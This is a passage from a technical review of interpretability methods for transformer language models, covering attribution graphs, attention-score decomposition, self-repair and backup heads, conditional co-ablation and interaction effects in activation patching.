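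The researchers then tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the ones that promote a capital, and the model named other states' capitals instead. In the most convincing test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

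### Clamping a feature over a range of layers

Testing a cross-layer feature is harder than clamping a neuron because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 unit of output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and in the original model the layer 2 output causes the layer 3 output. If a researcher adds 1 unit at each layer while the model runs, layer 3 produces 1 unit in response to the first addition and receives another directly, so its output increases by 2 units instead of 1.

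Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers. They clamp the MLP layers in that range to these outputs, let later MLP layers respond normally, and keep all attention weights at their original values. This makes the intervention path-specific, because changes can't spread through the MLP layers within the range or through any attention weights.

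The disadvantage is that some predictions can't fail. If the graph contains an edge from feature A to feature B and B reads from a layer inside the range, suppressing A must change B by the predicted amount, because the test repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Only effects beyond the range, such as those on a later-layer feature that B feeds into, provide new evidence. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the change in the model's actual answer the most important check.

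The researchers often had to clamp features to a negative multiple of their original values to change the answer, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They suggest that the features capture only part of each mechanism. In the case studies in *Circuit Tracing*, they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Because the researchers chose these settings, the tests support the direction of an effect better than its size.

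In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph one at a time, using a fixed range of three layers, and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the final output better than its direct edge to the output did, so the multi-step paths contain information that the direct edges lack.

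A stricter test applied the same changes to the local replacement model and to the original, using the 18-layer research model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the responses. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation caused them. Because they froze the attention weights in both models, these figures exclude any error from ignoring changes in attention.

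Other groups have also reported mixed results. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, and compares the graph's predictions with ablations in the original model. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more, mainly when the predicted influence was low or moderate.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features become active just before larger numbers in ordinary text, as expected. But the feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" promotes years above about 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it can promote 62 even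 when the war began in 1790. The neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found do adjust to the starting year. Another feature was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, so a graph for one prompt may describe a piece of the mechanism that other prompts don't use.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs and the calculation of the two-step effect in CLIP both hold attention fixed. They therefore trace effects through a head's values, but not through the queries and keys that determine its attention pattern.

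For example, suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value is 10 and 0.1 to one whose value is 0, so it outputs 9. An earlier component made the first token's key match the query. Removing that component would split the attention evenly and lower the output to 5. With the attention weights frozen, removing it leaves the output at 9, so its measured effect is zero.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which holding attention fixed leaves out almost all of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name. The graph omits the central step of induction, which is selecting that word because it followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly connects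 the letter B in the list of options to the answer "B" without showing how the model identified the right option.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which holding attention fixed made the graphs essentially useless. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, with this and other limitations such as large reconstruction errors, the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later studies have often accepted this limitation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that its edges are exact but exclude a feature's influence on attention patterns, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes attention in models that take both images and text.

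### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A few months after publishing the graphs, Anthropic researchers described a way to explain the attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax. If x_q is the stream at the position that is attending and x_k the stream at the position that may receive attention, the score is

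x_qᵀ M x_k,

where M is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The researchers write each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

T(i, j) = aᵢ aⱼ × fᵢᵀ M fⱼ.

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, and aⱼ and fⱼ are those of a feature on the key side. The terms for all the feature pairs, plus those for the constants and errors, add up exactly to the score.

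This is a second-order measurement in the sense of joint intervention. Removing query feature i lowers the score by the sum of all terms containing i, and removing key feature j lowers it by the sum of all terms containing j. Both sums include T(i, j), but removing both features eliminates it only once, so their removal interaction is −T(i, j). A large positive term means that the two features raise the score more together than they would separately. Because the score is a product, researchers can calculate these interactions from a single run. But the number of terms grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, one score from one head has 10,000 terms.

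Researchers also need to know which head is responsible for an edge in the graph. In the original graphs, an edge could run through chains of heads across many layers, and the number of possible chains grew exponentially with the number of layers the edge spanned. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to features that describe the residual stream after each layer, so that every edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear. They depend on gradients at the current activations and may hold only close to the prompt being studied.

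In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name respond to the earlier "Sally" both as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads supply the second piece of information. They attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This is the previous-token step from the induction studies, described by meaning instead of position.

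Kamath and colleagues tested the account by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts. This required intervening on 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads reduced the number needed by more than half, which suggests that some of those heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally".

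For the multiple-choice question, the key side contains a "correct answer" feature at the correct option. Suppressing this feature there and activating it at another option changed the model's answer to that other option. The researchers could not determine how the model decided which answer was correct, because reconstruction errors hid the earlier steps.

The researchers also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" when the two fit together, and other heads do so when they don't. The features that feed "Yes" and "No" depend on which of these heads are active. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some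 of the same heads also distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one.

These interventions are better evidence than the pairwise terms alone, because the terms explain the attention scores, not the resulting weights. If one pair of features adds 5 to every position's score, the attention weights after the softmax don't change, even if that pair is the largest term in every score. To explain why a head attends to one token, researchers also need to know why it doesn't attend to the others, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for those inhibitory effects by hand.

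### From one prompt to the general behaviour of a head

An explanation of one attention score may not predict others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairwise terms to study heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of texts. The tokenizer splits years such as "1776" into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the largest terms pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the remaining digits, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that the individual examples had not indicated.

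Another head shows why researchers need to look at features as well as words. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when only four did, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. This pattern didn't obviously explain why, in ordinary text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". The pairwise terms showed that a feature for Zambia was active at that "a". An earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity.

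Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But with the other African countries, the median was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains part of the head's behaviour but not why Ivory Coast had such a strong effect. Luger and colleagues regard their account of this head as partial.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts and explains high scores by how queries and keys align within them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. The sparser model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times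 fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of an average edge between features.

The tools are also becoming easier to use. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public library for building graphs of features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models.

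Researchers still have no replacement for attention layers that works as well as transcoders for MLP layers. A transcoder feature depends on a single weighted sum, which makes it fairly easy to describe, whereas a head compares two positions along many directions. Luger and colleagues expect that some useful units of attention will need only two to six such directions, but that others may need nearly as many as a whole head.

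## Self-repair: finding components that matter only after others are removed

Kamath and colleagues suspected that Claude's attention heads compensate for one another, which would be an example of self-repair. Self-repair can hide the importance of both a removed component and the components that replace it. Comparing direct and total effects shows how much repair takes place, but finding the components responsible usually requires removing several components together.

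### How much of a removed layer's effect comes back

McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They compared the layer's total effect on the score of the model's top answer with its direct effect.

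In most layers, and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each removal. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was removed, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it by less after the removal. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the removed layer was in the middle of the network.

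At some depths, the size of the repair was predictable from the removed layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers suppressing the output less, whereas attention layers contributed more when the removed layer was earlier.

This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope without it.

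### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used samples of general training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

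Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Let S be its divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the removal. For a head with no later components to respond to it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss because it amplifies everything that the other components wrote.

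The divisor tends to shrink because a head that strongly supports the right token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so the stream is shorter without it. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, normalisation made up for about 30% of the direct effect on average across many layers. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited the value for each token to between 0 and 100%, and counting negative values as zero raises the average.

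The rest of the repair came from later heads and MLP layers. In the MLP layers, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Backups and counterweights

A later component can repair damage by contributing more to the right answer or by opposing it less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these responses on the name task. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the repair into three parts: weaker opposition from heads that suppress the predicted name, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the change in normalisation.

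In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

Ahmad and colleagues think that even the components usually described as backups don't switch on when something is missing. On their dose scale, where +1 is the intact model and −1 is the value from the opposite prompt, a later component's contribution follows

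contribution = b + γ × dose,

where b and γ are constants. If γ is negative, they call the component a counterweight. Take b = 0.14 and γ = −0.07. The component contributes 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 at a dose of −1, so its contribution triples although its response to the dose never changes. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the name task followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

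An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports this gradual picture, although they describe the backups as dormant. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured how much removing one of the known backup heads then hurt performance, on average. The effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, whereas a backup with a threshold would have produced a jump. The heads matter about twice as much at the end as at the start, so a circuit that omits them is incomplete, whatever we call them.

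Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and repair on the name task seems to weaken with scale. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removals that reduced the direct effect by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model fully compensated, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the smaller model has more suppression to release, equal to about 25% of its logit difference compared with 5% in the larger one.

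### Measuring a candidate twice

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find the components that take over from a particular set. The researcher supplies this primary set, S, and the method measures the effect of removing each remaining component u twice, once with S present and once with S removed. If z₀ is the list of logits from the intact model and z(M) the list after removing a set M, the two effects are

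effect with S present = z₀ − z(u)

effect with S removed = z(S and u) subtracted from z(S).

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce each list to a single number, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average over prompts. A component's score is this number with other components removed minus the same number in the intact model. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores above zero because its effect grows. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, since it uses the whole output.

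The second measurement is necessary because a backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. Suppose the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where w is a fixed list of changes, q is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but nothing reads it. While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero. Removing b or n therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to each is zero. Once S is gone, b supplies all of w and n still does nothing. No score built only from each component's own activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model can distinguish them.

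### Adding up interactions of every order

The removal interaction between two components has a counterpart for larger sets. Let cost(A) be the effect of removing the set A, with cost 0 for the empty set. The interaction of a set T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) × cost(A),

where the sum runs over all subsets A of T and |T| is the number of components in T. For a single component this is its ordinary removal effect, and for two it is the removal interaction. For three it is

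I(a, b, u) = cost(a, b, u) − cost(a, b) − cost(a, u) − cost(b, u) + cost(a) + cost(b) + cost(u).

The alternating signs subtract the effects already accounted for by smaller sets. This is the inclusion-exclusion principle. It also works in reverse, so the effect of removing any set equals the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets.

That fact explains what the second measurement adds. The effect of u with S removed is cost(S and u) − cost(S). Written as sums of interactions, the two costs share every term that doesn't involve u, and these cancel. What remains is u's own removal effect plus every interaction between u and one or more members of S. Subtracting u's effect in the intact model leaves only the interactions. If S contains a and b, the difference is

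I(a, u) + I(b, u) + I(a, b, u).

If Y = min(1, A + B + C) and all three components equal 1, removing any one or two of them leaves Y at 1. All the pairwise interactions are therefore zero, and testing every pair would reveal no effect. Removing all three reduces Y to 0. With A and B as the primary set, the effect of removing C grows from 0 when they are present to 1 when they are removed, and this increase is the three-way interaction.

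The number of possible interactions between u and S doubles with each component added to S, but conditional co-ablation needs only two runs per candidate and one for S alone. On the name task, this is about half of the 567 runs needed to measure only the pairwise interactions between candidates and name movers. Pairwise measurements identified the known backups in this circuit almost as well, so the main practical benefit of conditional co-ablation here was needing fewer runs rather than capturing higher-order terms.

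The method can't show which orders of interaction are responsible, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. Comparing only the sizes of effects can also hide a change of sign. If removing u lowers a score by 2 in the intact model but raises it by 2 after S is removed, the difference in size is zero, so the method assigns u a zero. The direct effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changed sign in this way.

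### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name-finding circuit, with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight backup name movers as the heads to find. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57 on their prompts.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
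| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two units, the interaction between their removals is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of eleven heads, the damage was roughly additive.

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking of the 141 candidate heads by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard importance measure from the intact model, a gradient method, scored 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, because many of the top-ranked heads were already important before the removal.

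Ranking heads by the difference between the two effect sizes gave an AUC of 0.941, but put only four of the eight backups in the top eight and about six in the top twenty. Ranking by the ratio did better, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

The intact model also contains more information about backups than the standard scores capture. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, so joint removal isn't the only way to find candidate backups. This is consistent with the argument about identical components, which concerns scores that consider each component separately.

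The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to make another list of five heads, which attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

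### Whether the selected heads carry the repair

The effect of removing a head could grow after other heads are removed, even if that head repaired nothing. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. The selected heads' response therefore supports the answer. A larger drop does not necessarily mean a better selection of heads. Freezing the eight heads most correlated with the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.97, but that set matched the known backups less well in other tests.

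Gong and colleagues next added the selected heads to a version of the circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how the full model and the circuit responded to losing the name movers. This measure is narrower than the test by Wang and colleagues, which considered many different removals.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With 8 random heads | 0.50 |
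| With the 8 known backups | 0.30 |
| With the top 8 from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the 8 heads whose removal has the largest effect after the name movers are gone | 0.18 |

The last row had the best score, although that set contained only one known backup and freezing it caused a drop of only 0.03. A circuit can evidently match the size of the model's response without including the heads that produce it. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the known backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, slightly less than the 1.24 for random heads, and by 1.71 for the set in the last row.

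Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to repair in twelve experiments covering four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small. The ranking from conditional co-ablation agreed with these measurements in eleven of the twelve experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each one, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, selected ten more heads, and measured how much removing all fourteen hurt the model's predictions on repeated text. Across the eight models, the selected heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as random heads. In five of the models, they also did more damage than the next ten induction heads.

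These results show that the method selects important heads in many models, but they do not show that those heads were backups. Removing heads selected with a gradient score from the intact model did slightly more damage on average, so many of the important heads could probably have been found without the joint removal.

### The objection that removals create unnatural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an intervention can easily put a network into an unnatural state, where its response may reveal little about how it normally operates. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that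 patching individual neurons can produce unnatural states in this way unless the natural region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

Some departures from natural activations are harmless because they don't affect the computation in later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a small network distinguishes class A from class B, and one of its hidden units is inactive on every natural input. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B. The network then outputs A, as expected, but only because the normally inactive unit has become active, while the units that usually signal A are at zero. The experiment appears to confirm an account of how the network recognises A, although no natural input uses that pathway. Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying such cases.

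Self-repair could easily be this kind of artefact. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but found that the part due to normalisation was a side effect of changing the residual stream's length. They suggest that other cases might have equally uninteresting explanations, and recommend freezing normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most.

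The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to disturbance in general. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in the size of the change to the model's output. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC for the known backups was only about 0.40 on new prompts, which is worse than chance.

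Freezing normalisation didn't remove the result either. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth while the average growth of other heads became negative. Replacing heads with averages instead of zeros gave an AUC of 0.974, and replacing them with their values from other prompts gave 0.961. Gupta and colleagues also observed repair after milder damage, in which they left ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M running but stored their weights at low precision with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

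These controls make a general reaction to disturbance unlikely, but they don't rule out a hidden pathway that becomes active only when the name movers are removed. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for hidden pathways in four language models. They limited later neurons to their natural ranges and checked whether a successful patch still worked. With standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside those ranges. The same check caught 80% to 94% of successes that relied on pathways they had planted to push neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Their experiments also patched activations to change an answer, so they don't directly test what happens after a component is removed.

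Ordinary text provides more direct evidence for the name-finding circuit. Rushing and Nanda report that, on a wider range of text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model. The backups can therefore copy names without an intervention, even if they rarely do so on the prompts that Wang and colleagues chose.

### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation finds the components that compensate for a primary set of components, but the analyst has to supply that set. The set doesn't have to be complete. The AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers, and 0.97 with two. Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. When the circuit's induction heads were used as the primary set instead, the AUC was 0.36.

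On the name task, Gong and colleagues could identify the three name movers from the intact model alone, by looking for heads that attend to the right name, copy it and contribute most to the answer. That search relied on knowing that the model solves the task by copying a name. For a behaviour nobody has studied, researchers would first have to discover how the model produces it.

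## Interaction effects inside ordinary activation patching results

Even without a primary set to remove, researchers can measure how much a component depends on the rest of the model. They compare noising, which corrupts the component in the clean run, with denoising, which restores it in the corrupted run. The two often give different results, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. For the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small, this interaction cancels almost 90% of the effect measured by denoising.

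### Four runs and two measurements

Suppose a researcher studies one attention head with a clean and a corrupted prompt. The head adds its output to a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier layers, and the other heads in its layer add theirs at the same point. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything in this sum except the head's own output the bypass, because it carries information past the head. The head and the bypass can each take their values from either prompt, which gives four possible runs.

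| Run | Bypass | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted |

Later layers respond normally in all four. If Y is the output measure, usually the logit difference, then

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

INT = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted).

The definitions of the natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction (INT) imply that NIE = PIE + INT. A positive INT means the head matters more when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and a negative INT means it matters less.

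The names can mislead because papers use them differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention and use PIE for what Pearl originally called the natural indirect effect. Their NIE is what the self-repair studies call a component's total effect. Which effect counts as "pure" also depends on which prompt is the baseline. PIE measures the effect of changing the head while the bypass stays corrupted, and NIE measures it while the bypass stays clean. Swapping the labels of the two prompts therefore swaps the two measurements, apart from a change of sign. Both measurements depend on the state of the bypass, so neither gives the effect of the head in isolation.

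### Redundant and dependent components

The earlier two-component examples show what INT detects. Let A be the component under study and B the bypass, with both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Output | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | INT | Removal interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
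| Y = A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

INT is negative for the redundant pair, which only denoising detects, and positive for the dependent pair, which only noising detects.

INT and the removal interaction have opposite signs because they subtract in opposite orders. The removal interaction is the drop in output from removing A when B is absent, minus the drop when B is present. INT is the effect of A when the bypass is clean, minus its effect when the bypass is corrupted. If corrupting the bypass counts as removing B, the two formulas contain the same four outputs with opposite signs.

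In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda described the same contrast in terms of AND and OR gates. In an invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean output already reflects both words, but denoising the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The head therefore has a positive INT and the neuron an INT of zero. In a long chain of this kind, denoising tends to pick out the last components.

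INT does not detect every problem with single-component tests. In the erasure example, NIE, PIE and INT are all zero.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also work out what determines the size of INT. Let z be the residual stream just after the head writes to it in the corrupted run, and let Ψ map the stream through the later layers to the final output measure. Going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the head's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs evaluate Ψ at z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

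PIE is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if the slope in the direction δ_M changes as the bypass moves by δ_B. That change of slope is a second derivative, so for smooth functions

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. INT can therefore be large only if the head's output changes a lot, the bypass changes a lot, and the function bends between the four runs. As a small example, take Ψ(z) = z², with z = 0 in the corrupted run, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. PIE is 1² − 0² = 1, and NIE is 3² − 2² = 5. The difference is 4, which equals 1 × 2 × 2, since the second derivative of z² is 2.

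Because the average covers the whole parallelogram, it includes curvature that a derivative at the clean run would miss. Researchers can calculate INT directly from the four runs, without computing any derivatives.

INT is zero if either the head or the bypass is the same for both prompts, or if the effects of changing them add up. The effects add up when Ψ is linear, and also when Ψ is nonlinear but the head and the bypass affect separate terms of a sum. For example, INT is zero if Ψ = x² + y², the head changes only x, and the bypass changes only y.

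Since Ψ includes the output measure, the choice of measure can create an interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the head and the bypass each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. INT is zero in logits, but the probability of the right answer rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with one addition and to 50% with both. In percentage points, PIE is about 10, NIE is about 38 and INT is about 28.

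Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked how INT depends on distance by gradually moving the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. INT was negative for the name mover head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

### How often the two rankings agree

Most circuit studies rank components by their patching effects, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 small by average NIE and by average PIE and compared the results. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

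| Task | Difference between the prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word associated with gender | 0.603 |
| Year comparison | The starting year | 0.513 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with three unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year comparison.

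Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, as the curvature result predicts. Heimersheim and Nanda had noticed something similar in practice and recommend small changes to the prompt for exploratory work, partly because such changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

Symmetry in the dataset may also make the average noising and denoising effects agree. When the two names are swapped, the corrupted prompt is also a valid test of the task, with the opposite answer. If the researcher uses each pair in both orders, the noising effect in one order equals the denoising effect in the other. For example, a head might have an NIE of 3 and a PIE of 1 in one order, and an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 3 in the other. Both averages are then 2, and the average INT is zero even though INT is large in each order. The same holds when singular and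 plural subjects are swapped. High agreement between averages on such datasets is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small on individual prompts.

Low correlations also need some caution, because most heads have almost no effect on any one task and their order is close to arbitrary. On the name task in GPT-2 small, head 5.8 ranks 59th with a PIE of +0.001, while head 0.10 ranks 129th with a PIE of −0.012. Larger models may have more such heads, which would lower the correlation even if the important heads kept the same ranks. But the NIE and PIE rankings for the name task also differ on important heads, since the head with the largest NIE ranks 133rd by PIE.

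Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested transformers made with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to evaluate circuit-finding methods because they know the true circuit from the program. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

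This is because the Tracr compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines its output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. A circuit-finding method could do very well on these models without handling backups or dependencies between components, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on a trained language model.

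### Backup, context-dependent and harmful heads

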